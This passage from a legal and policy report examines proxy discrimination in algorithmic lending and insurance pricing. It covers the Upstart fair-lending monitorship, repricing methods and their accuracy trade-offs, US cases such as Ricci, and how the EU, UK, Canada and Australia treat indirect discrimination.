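Upstart rejected the 10-point range because it preferred to compare two models directly on the same data. Suppose the current model's errors on five subsets are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and an alternative's errors are 4 points higher on each. The current model averages 100 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 104 is within the monitor's range, even though the alternative did worse on all five subsets.

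Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some subsets are harder to predict than others, but this affects both models and is weak evidence of which is better. The monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing. The monitor calculated that using 15 results instead of 5 would have narrowed the range to about 5 points, with no change in Upstart's business.

But the monitor was right that a real difference can be too small to matter. Upstart usually wanted an improvement of at least 1 point before replacing a model, so it had little basis for calling a smaller loss unacceptable. Model 2's loss of 4.8 points is a harder case. In a separate test, the monitor found that an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the original period but only 0.4 points worse on later ones. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose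 the variables. A tolerance based on profit, with an allowance for uncertainty, would have addressed the business need more directly than either side's method.

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on equal measured accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt a less discriminatory model. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 90% threshold. It also developed its own search method, adversarial debiasing, which the monitor did not validate. In this method, a second model detects disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. Upstart planned to use it only when a group's relative approval rate fell below 80%, citing the cost.

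The monitor had relied partly on Regulation B's official commentary on disparate impact, which the CFPB has since removed. A personal lender that refused a similar recommendation today would face more legal risk from state law than from the federal regulator.

### What different repricing methods give up

The urban and rural example allows a direct comparison of several ways to change a price. The loss of accuracy below is the percentage by which each method reduces the original model's ability to explain cost differences.

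| Method | Urban and rural prices | Gap between groups | Accuracy lost | Data on group membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware price | $580 and $320 | $156 | None | None |
| Discrimination-free price | $550 and $350 | $120 | 5% | Needed with claims, for at least some customers |
| Fairness penalty that halves the gap | $515 and $385 | $78 | 25% | Needed to fit the model |
| Territory removed | $450 for everyone | $0 | 100% | Needed only to measure the gap |

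Small corrections cause little loss because the loss grows with the square of the price change. In a real tariff, other variables can partly replace one that is removed, so removing it would cause a smaller loss but also close less of the gap.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, propose a method for premiums that include an extra charge for uncertainty. The insurer uses protected traits to model losses but not to quote an individual's price. It then makes the smallest adjustment to the probabilities behind the price that ensures a small change in the protected trait does not affect it. With several protected traits, such an adjustment may not exist, so Miao and Pesenti correct for each trait separately and combine the results.

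Their method also requires expected losses for customers with the same permitted characteristics to stay the same. That prevents cross-subsidies, but it means only the charge for uncertainty can change. If the premium equals expected claims, urban drivers still pay $580 and rural drivers $320, so the proxy effect remains. The approach suits an insurer that wants to keep prices close to cost, but it would do little for a plaintiff challenging the $156 gap.

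Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, combine several pricing models and search for the best compromises between accuracy and three kinds of fairness. They compare average premiums for men and women, check whether similar customers pay similar prices, and estimate whether a customer's premium would change if their sex were different. The search produces a set of options in which improving one measure means worsening another, and a scoring rule picks a balanced one. No single model was best on every measure. XGBoost, a machine-learning method, was more accurate than a generalized linear model but had larger disparities.

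The combined approach achieved a better balance than any single model, which is unsurprising because Boonen and colleagues designed it to do so. It can help show a regulator the trade-offs of each choice. The scoring rule does not determine how much accuracy a smaller gap between men and women is worth, so someone still has to make and defend that judgment.

### Why a fairer cost model may not give fairer prices

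These methods mostly correct the insurer's estimate of cost, which may not change the price customers pay. Suppose the insurer reduces its cost estimate for urban drivers from $580 to $550. If its demand model predicts that most of them will stay at any price up to $640, it may charge $640 both before and after the correction, with only the markup in its records rising from $60 to $90.

Adverse selection can also undo a correction. At the discrimination-free prices, rural drivers pay $350 but cost $320 to insure, so a rival can attract them by offering $330. The first insurer is then left with urban drivers, who cost more than they pay.

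In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker cite two 2025 studies that reached the same general conclusion, that fairness rules for the cost model do not necessarily produce fair prices in the market. A company should therefore calculate the gap for each candidate from final quotes, after markups and caps. The Upstart monitor could do this only approximately, because lenders on the platform used the same core model with different pricing strategies and approval cutoffs. Huang and Hooker also cite research suggesting that firms invest less in accurate models when they expect a rule requiring equal outcomes.

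### Can a company use race to correct its model?

Every search for a less discriminatory alternative requires information about race, at least to measure the gap in prices between groups. This creates a conflict within discrimination law, because a company that changes its model to reduce a disparate impact may face a disparate treatment claim from customers who would have paid less under the old model. The risk depends on how the company uses the information about race.

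A lender that used race to set individual prices, for example by giving Black applicants a discount to offset the effect of credit scores, would clearly be treating customers differently because of race, whatever its motive. Using race only to test a finished model carries much less legal risk, because the result doesn't affect the price and no one could bring or defend a disparate-impact case without such a test.

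The difficult cases are between these two. In the search described above, the insurer could use race to compare finished models and choose the one that uses recorded mileage. Or it could add a fairness penalty, so that race influences the fitted coefficients even though the final formula doesn't use a customer's race as an input.

The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. White candidates did much better, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city discarded the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

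The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that New Haven had rejected the exam results because of race, which was disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer could reject results for that reason only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The city had no such basis, because the exams were job-related and it lacked strong evidence of an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

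Someone challenging a model search would say that the insurer did the same thing when it looked at the results by race, disliked them and chose a different model. They would add that the insurer might have kept the original model if the races had been reversed.

Defenders of the search can distinguish it from *Ricci* by its timing. The firefighters had studied for months and taken an exam under announced rules before the city took away what they had earned. An insurer that compares models before using any of them takes nothing from anyone. The *Ricci* majority said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. This argument works well for a new product but is weaker for existing customers, because the insurer can calculate exactly whose premiums will rise at renewal.

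A careful search may also provide the evidence that New Haven lacked in *Ricci*. If the mileage model is as accurate as the current one and has a smaller gap, the insurer has a specific reason to think it could lose a disparate-impact case by keeping the current model, which it could use to defend the switch. That defense is much weaker if the insurer gives up substantial accuracy to close the gap. It is uncertain how far courts will apply *Ricci*, a Title VII case, to housing or credit.

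The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which struck down race-conscious college admissions, strengthened the case against race-conscious adjustments. Black and colleagues reply that the decision rested on the Constitution's equal protection clause, which does not directly bind private companies. But Harvard is a private university, and the Court applied the same standard to it through Title VI. A customer who paid more could try a similar argument against an insurer under Section 1981.

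Their better reply is that the colleges had considered applicants' race when deciding whom to admit, whereas a company choosing between models applies the same formula to everyone. A federal appeals court accepted related reasoning in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), upholding a race-neutral admissions policy that a Virginia school board had adopted amid concern about diversity. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

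Black and colleagues concede that some techniques, such as training a model to equalize selection rates, may raise legal concerns. A fairness penalty can lead a model to infer race and compensate for it. Suppose a minority group pays more because more of its members are under 25. If the penalty is large enough, the model can close the gap by giving a discount to anyone whose address, credit and shopping data suggest membership in the group. The discount would then go to white customers who fit that profile but not to young minority customers who don't. This is proxy discrimination in the other direction, and the insurer would struggle to defend it as a correction for inaccurate pricing.

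Upstart's treatment of colleges raises a similar question. Before the monitorship, Upstart began adjusting graduate incomes at schools where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group, so that these schools as a group had the same average as the rest. If a school's graduates earned 10% more than the average for such schools, the formula treated them as earning 10% more than the overall average. The formula used the racial makeup of an applicant's school, though not the applicant's own race, which makes it harder to defend than dropping the income variable, which would have required no racial adjustment.

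The discrimination-free price is easier to defend than a large penalty, because it uses race during fitting only to remove what the other variables reveal about race. A court could still reject it if the court objected to any use of race in building a model. Replacing or dropping a variable after testing carries the least legal risk.

Regulation B's 2026 commentary also covers proxies meant to help a protected group. A lender that kept a variable because it raised Black applicants' scores could therefore face a complaint from the regulator, even though the regulator no longer objects to unintended gaps between groups.

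## How other jurisdictions treat proxy variables

In the United States, the basic dispute is still whether a price's effects should ever make it unlawful. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have largely settled that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, usually under the name indirect discrimination. They have not settled whether a company may set prices using a variable that predicts cost and also tracks a protected trait. They usually allow it if the company can justify it, but they differ on what counts as a justification and on which variables are too closely tied to the trait to be justified.

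### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with that trait at a particular disadvantage. The two correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact.

Whether a practice counts as direct or indirect discrimination often decides the case. A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. It usually cannot justify direct discrimination, even with excellent claims data.

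Two EU directives prohibit discrimination in the sale of goods and services. The first, from 2000, covers racial or ethnic origin, and the second, from 2004, covers sex. Both set minimum standards, and most member states go further in their own laws, as Xin and Huang note in *Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing*.

In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending the ban to religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but the proposal needs unanimous approval from the member states and has never received it. The Commission moved to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 and had revived it by July, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission's *Letter to Ministers* lists it among the priority files for 2026.

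### Test-Achats and the end of prices based on sex

The 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums, but it let member states make an exception where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. A Belgian consumer organization, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exception, according to *CJEU*, a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception, effective December 21, 2012.

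The Court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable, and that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's purpose. It did not say that the insurers' statistics were wrong. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the Court, had objected that insurers were using sex as a convenient proxy for habits that are harder to measure.

The ruling left open what insurers could do with variables that correlate with sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow them if they are "true risk factors in their own right." A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not for a driver's height or weight.

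Suppose that a large engine adds €100 to expected claims for both men and women, and that men cost €80 more than women with the same engine, for some reason missing from the data. Men make up 70% of drivers with large engines and 30% of those with small ones. If a woman with a small engine costs €400, the four groups look like this:

| | Women | Men | Unaware price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small engine | €400 | €480 | €424 |
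| Large engine | €500 | €580 | €556 |

The unaware prices differ by €132, of which €100 comes from the engine and €32 from the higher chance that the driver is a man. The guidelines clearly permit insurers to use engine size, but they do not say whether the insurer may charge the extra €32. If body weight predicted claims only because it correlates with sex, its whole effect on the price would be of the same kind as the €32, which explains why the Commission rejects the use of body weight.

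A European insurer could remove the €32 more easily than an American insurer could remove the influence of race. The guidelines let insurers record customers' sex and use it in internal calculations, as long as it does not lead to different premiums for individual men and women. If half of all drivers are men, the discrimination-free formula gives prices of €440 and €540, regardless of the driver's sex.

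Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, read the guidelines as banning only variables that correlate with sex and have no effect of their own on claims. On this reading, an insurer may keep a true risk factor that discriminates indirectly. They propose that the insurer show it uses such a factor fairly by checking that, among customers who pay the same premium, average claims equal that premium at every value of the factor.

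The check works for engine size but generally not for sex. Among drivers with small engines, men cost the insurer €480 and women €400, yet both pay €424. Without other data to explain the difference, the insurer could pass the check for sex only by charging men and women different premiums, which *Test-Achats* forbids.

There is some evidence that other variables partly replaced sex in insurance pricing after the ban. In a 2015 paper, the economist Stephen McDonald found that car insurance prices for young British drivers fell in mostly female occupations relative to mostly male ones. Occupation could affect risk directly, since some jobs involve more driving, but that would not explain why its effect on prices changed when insurers stopped using sex. The change does not prove that insurers intended to evade the ban, since refitting their models without sex would have the same effect.

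The EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex does not extend to workplace pensions. According to the Commission's guidelines, EU law allows different pension benefits for men and women if actuarial data justify them. American law is nearly the reverse. *Manhart* stopped an employer from charging women more for their pensions, but many states let car insurers price by sex.

### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

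The leading European case on proxies for ethnicity is about electricity meters. In mostly Roma districts, the Bulgarian supplier CHEZ installed them six to seven meters above the ground, so high that customers could hardly read them. Elsewhere it installed them below two meters. CHEZ said it was preventing tampering and theft. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in one of the Roma districts but was not Roma herself, complained of discrimination.

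In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a claimant who was not a member of the ethnic group concerned could still rely on the race directive, because it protects anyone who suffers from discrimination on ethnic grounds. The same reasoning could help the customer in the earlier example who fits all three clues to minority-group membership but does not belong to the group.

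The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though some residents were not Roma. The Bulgarian court could consider that CHEZ used high meters only in districts known to be mostly Roma, that it had said in other cases that Roma did most of the tampering, and that it had offered no evidence of the tampering, calling it "common knowledge." If these facts created a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons were unrelated to ethnicity.

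The judgment also limits neutral criteria to those that rely on factors "different from and not equivalent to" the protected trait. A variable that identified an ethnic group almost perfectly might therefore count as the trait itself.

An insurer that raised prices in certain postcodes because Roma families lived there would clearly discriminate directly. A model that gives weight to a postcode only because it indicates ethnicity is harder to classify. The insurer would say that it kept the variable because it predicts claims. A claimant could reply that the postcode predicts claims only through ethnicity, and that the insurer, by keeping it after an audit revealed this, acted for a reason relating to ethnic origin. That argument is plausible, but *CHEZ* concerned a human decision, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have applied the case to a pricing model.

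A later judgment is less favorable to claimants. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car-loan applicant for extra identification because his driving license showed he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The lender required this of everyone born outside the EU and a few neighboring countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin and the rule did not single out a particular ethnic group.

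In 2021 Alessandro Fabris and colleagues published an audit of Italian car insurance in which they changed drivers' details one at a time and compared the quotes. They found that sex and birthplace both directly affected prices, and that in extreme cases a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. An insurer could cite *Jyske Finans* in its defense, but that case concerned a rule for everyone born outside Europe, and a surcharge for people born in one particular country is much easier to connect with an ethnic group.

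### How a company justifies indirect discrimination

If the Bulgarian court found no direct discrimination, CHEZ would still have to justify its practice. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the electricity supply were legitimate aims. It then required more evidence than insurers usually expect to provide. An insurer that used postcodes would face similar questions:

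1. Does the evidence show that the risk exists now? CHEZ had to prove the extent of the tampering and explain why there was still a major risk some 25 years later.
2. Does the practice help? The Court thought that high meters probably did prevent tampering.
3. Could a less restrictive practice solve the problem? Other suppliers had reportedly returned their meters to a normal height and used different techniques.
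4. Even if there is no equally effective alternative, is the harm out of proportion to the aim?

In Europe, an insurer could lose because its variable does too much harm, even if the variable is necessary and nobody can find a good alternative. The usual American test does not include this final step.

The Court strongly suggested that CHEZ should lose on this point because the practice was offensive and stigmatizing, and because it affected every resident although most had done nothing wrong. Taken literally, the second reason would threaten all pricing by area, which charges careful drivers for their neighbors' claims. A court would probably treat an ordinary postcode surcharge more leniently, because it does not publicly mark a district's residents as thieves. CHEZ agreed to lower the meters before the national court ruled, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

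The rules on evidence also favor claimants, who need only establish facts that suggest discrimination. The company must then prove there was none. National courts must make sure that a company's refusal to disclose information does not defeat the purpose of the directive. Such a rule could have helped the plaintiffs in *Huskey*, who spent months trying to find out which tools State Farm used.

Customers can also obtain information through data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. Such an explanation would help a customer identify a suspected proxy but would not show whether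 outcomes differ between groups.

### The AI Act and data on ethnicity

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use certain high-risk systems, but it does not define when a price is discriminatory. Annex III lists systems for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. It does not cover car and home insurance pricing.

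The provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. A life or health insurer must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to December 2, 2027. Insurers will not have to comply for systems already in use by then unless they significantly change the design. It is unclear whether refitting a model on new claims data would count.

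The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) have a section on insurance pricing. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, Hadjistyllis (2026) says the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the EU AI Act. The definition of an AI system matters because many insurers still use generalized linear models, which are much simpler than what most people think of as AI.

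Article 4a of the 2026 regulation, a new rule on sensitive data, may have a larger practical effect. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, which makes it hard to test prices for bias. Article 4a lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must also limit access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need it.

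The rule covers AI systems that are not high-risk, so a car insurer can use it too, but it does not require the insurer to test anything. The insurer would also still have to obtain the data. France, for example, keeps very few official statistics on ethnicity, so an insurer there would have little to compare its prices with. The ban on sharing data with other parties could also make it harder to use a trusted intermediary to match prices with ethnicity records.

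### The Equality Act in the United Kingdom

Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination in Great Britain. A claimant has to show that a company applies a provision, criterion or practice to everyone, and that it puts both the claimant and others who share the claimant's protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The company then has to show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim."

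In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), minority candidates had passed a civil-service test at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove the disparity and its connection with the test, but not the reason for the disparity. A British customer could therefore challenge the use of postcodes in pricing without showing why people of one ethnicity live where prices are higher.

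The Act treats insurance differently depending on the characteristic:

- Insurers may use age if their assessment of risk relies on relevant information from a source they can reasonably trust.
- For disability, the information must meet the same standard, and the insurer's decision must also be reasonable.
- They may not use sex to set individual premiums for new policies. The UK changed its law after *Test-Achats* and kept the rule when it left the EU. In Clifford Chance's *Update on Test Achats* (2012), the law firm warned that the Commission's guidelines still left some gray areas.
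- There is no exception for race.

An insurer whose postcode factor disadvantages an ethnic group must therefore meet the ordinary proportionality test. The insurer would naturally rely on claims data for each area, but the court could also ask whether a less harmful variable would work. Since January 2024, section 19A of the Act has let people without the protected characteristic sue if they suffer substantially the same disadvantage as those who have it, which preserves the principle that helped Nikolova in *CHEZ*.

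Britain appears to have no reported judgment on whether using postcodes to price insurance is indirect racial discrimination. A claimant's potential gain is small compared with the cost of suing. If the discrimination was unintentional, the court must consider other remedies before it awards damages, and Britain has no general system of class actions like the American one.

### The "ethnicity penalty" in British car insurance

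The best-known British evidence comes from a March 2022 study of car insurance by the charity Citizens Advice. The charity analyzed about 18,000 insurance costs reported by people who had come to it for help with debt. Among them, people of color paid an average of £250 a year more than white people.

The charity then collected about 650 quotes by mystery shopping. Quotes did not differ significantly when the customer's name suggested a different ethnicity, but they were at least £280 a year higher in areas where people of color made up more than half the population. Citizens Advice reported that crime, road accidents and deprivation could not account for the difference. It called the extra cost an "ethnicity penalty" and estimated the total at £213 million a year.

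The result for names is good evidence that insurers in the sample were not reacting to a customer's apparent ethnicity. The result for areas suggests territorial pricing, as in ProPublica's study of Illinois, but the evidence about risk is weaker because Citizens Advice relied on public data about local conditions, while ProPublica had insurers' payouts by ZIP code. Two areas with the same number of accidents can have very different claims costs, for example if one has more injuries or more expensive repairs.

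The £250 figure is less informative because people seeking debt advice are not typical drivers and the comparison did not adjust for age, car or driving record.

The Association of British Insurers responded that its members do not use ethnicity to set prices. The mystery shopping supports this, and it is probably true, but it is not a defense to a claim under section 19. Insurers would need to show that the postcode factor is proportionate using insurance claims data, which outside researchers cannot check without the insurers' records.

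The FCA warned in 2018 that home insurers might be using data, including data from outside suppliers, that implicitly related to race or ethnicity. Its main response has been the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required financial firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. An insurer could find a gap this way, but the duty does not specify how large a gap is acceptable.

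Another FCA rule directly addresses one cause of price gaps. Since January 2022, it has barred car and home insurers from charging renewing customers more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. This removes much of the extra markup on people who rarely shop around, without requiring proof that they belong to a protected group.

In 2024, the BBC found that car insurance quotes for the same driver were about a third higher in the most ethnically diverse areas of England. The British government set up a motor insurance taskforce that October, partly out of concern that high premiums affected ethnic minorities and people on low incomes most.

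### Canada's practical-alternative test

In Canada, insurers in most provinces can still price openly by sex, but whether they can justify doing so depends on the alternatives available. In the leading case, *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992), Michael Bates, a 20-year-old single man, had complained in 1983 that he paid more for car insurance because of his age, sex and marital status. Ontario's Human Rights Code allowed insurers to make such distinctions on "reasonable and bona fide grounds."

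The Supreme Court of Canada held that a distinction is reasonable if it is based on a sound and accepted insurance practice and there is no practical alternative. To be bona fide, it must be an honest business practice that is not intended to defeat people's rights under the Code. The insurer had to prove that the distinction was both reasonable and bona fide.

Zurich's data showed that young single men had more accidents and more expensive claims, which satisfied the first part of the test. But the majority did not consider the statistics enough on their own, because human rights law exists partly to stop companies from judging individuals by group averages. Zurich still won, five to two, because in 1983 the industry had no data that would have let it set prices another way. The majority warned that insurers could not rely on this lack of data indefinitely.

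Justice Beverley McLachlin, one of the two dissenting judges, objected that insurers should not benefit from the absence of data they had failed to collect. The other, Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé, wanted evidence of a causal connection with risk, not just a correlation.

McLachlin's objection is persuasive, since under the majority's test an insurer could keep using a questionable variable by never studying its replacements. That test has also become harder for insurers to meet as technology has improved, because a driver who brought the same complaint today could point to telematics. The insurer would have to explain why telematics was not a practical alternative, perhaps because many customers refuse to be tracked or because the data predict claims less well for new drivers.

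The practical-alternative test resembles the last step of the American disparate-impact test, except that the insurer has the burden of proof. It applies even when the insurer uses the protected trait openly, so a true risk factor that merely correlates with sex should be at least as easy to justify as sex itself.

The insurance exception in Ontario's Human Rights Code does not mention race, so a neutral variable that disadvantages a racial group falls under a separate section on "constructive discrimination." The company must show that the requirement is reasonable and bona fide, and that accommodating the group would cause undue hardship. Courts developed this standard mainly for jobs and services, where accommodation might mean changing a uniform rule or a work schedule. It is unclear how a company would accommodate a group disadvantaged by a postal-code surcharge, because lowering the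 price for one group means raising it for others or accepting less revenue.

Regulators have settled some of these disputes by banning variables. Ontario, for example, does not allow car insurers to use credit history.

### Australia's exemptions for actuarial data

Australia has separate federal statutes on discrimination by sex, disability, age and race. The first three include exemptions for insurers. In general, the insurer must base the distinction on actuarial or statistical data that it is reasonable to rely on, and the distinction must be reasonable given the data. The disability and age statutes also require insurers to consider other relevant factors, and let them rely on those factors alone if they have no data and cannot reasonably obtain any. To qualify for the exemption under the sex statute, an insurer must give customers access to the data if they ask.

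An insurer needs to do this work before it makes the decision. In *Ingram v. QBE* (2015), a Victorian tribunal considered a travel policy that excluded all claims caused by mental illness. A student had canceled a school trip after developing depression, and QBE refused to pay. The tribunal ruled against QBE, which had not shown that it relied on suitable data when it wrote the exclusion. The case arose under a state law with a similar exemption and concerned coverage, not price. But an insurer that let a model choose its variables and looked for reasons only after a complaint could face the same difficulty.

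Australia's Racial Discrimination Act has no exemption for insurance, but it may make indirect racial discrimination harder to prove than other kinds. It prohibits imposing a requirement that is unreasonable in the circumstances if people of a particular race cannot comply with it and it impairs their rights. This test is hard to apply to prices, since a customer can usually comply with a higher premium by paying it. The claimant also generally has to prove that the requirement is unreasonable, while under the other three statutes the company has to prove that it is reasonable.

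In December 2022, the Australian Human Rights Commission and the Actuaries Institute issued guidance on AI in insurance pricing and underwriting. It advises insurers to consider the risk of proxies when they choose their data, to test their models' results, and to record why they believe a distinction is reasonable. The guidance is not binding and sets no limit on price gaps and no statistical test for a proxy.

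Xin and Huang knew of no legal framework, in Australia or elsewhere, that explicitly assessed indirect discrimination in insurance. They observed that regulators had mainly restricted particular proxies instead. Colorado later tried to write a test for such discrimination but had not finished it by late 2026.

### The four systems compared

| | Test | Justification | Who proves what | Where proxies remain unclear |
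|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A neutral practice puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage | Legitimate aim; appropriate, necessary and proportionate means | Claimant shows facts suggesting discrimination; company disproves it or justifies the practice | Whether a model that infers ethnicity discriminates directly; how much of a true risk factor's effect may come from sex |
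| United Kingdom | A neutral practice puts a protected group and the claimant at a particular disadvantage | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim; special rules for age and disability in insurance | Claimant shows the disadvantage; company justifies the practice | Whether claims data justify a postcode factor that tracks ethnicity |
| Canada (Ontario) | A distinction by a protected trait, or a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group | For age, sex, disability and marital or family status in insurance, sound practice and no practical alternative; for race, reasonable requirement and undue hardship | Claimant shows the distinction or disadvantage; company justifies it | Whether telematics is a practical alternative; what accommodation means for a price |
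| Australia | An unreasonable condition that disadvantages a protected group | For sex, age and disability, reasonable reliance on actuarial data; no insurance exemption for race | Company proves reasonableness or an exemption, except that the claimant generally proves unreasonableness for race | Whether a higher price is a condition people cannot comply with; whether a model's output is enough to show reasonable reliance on data |
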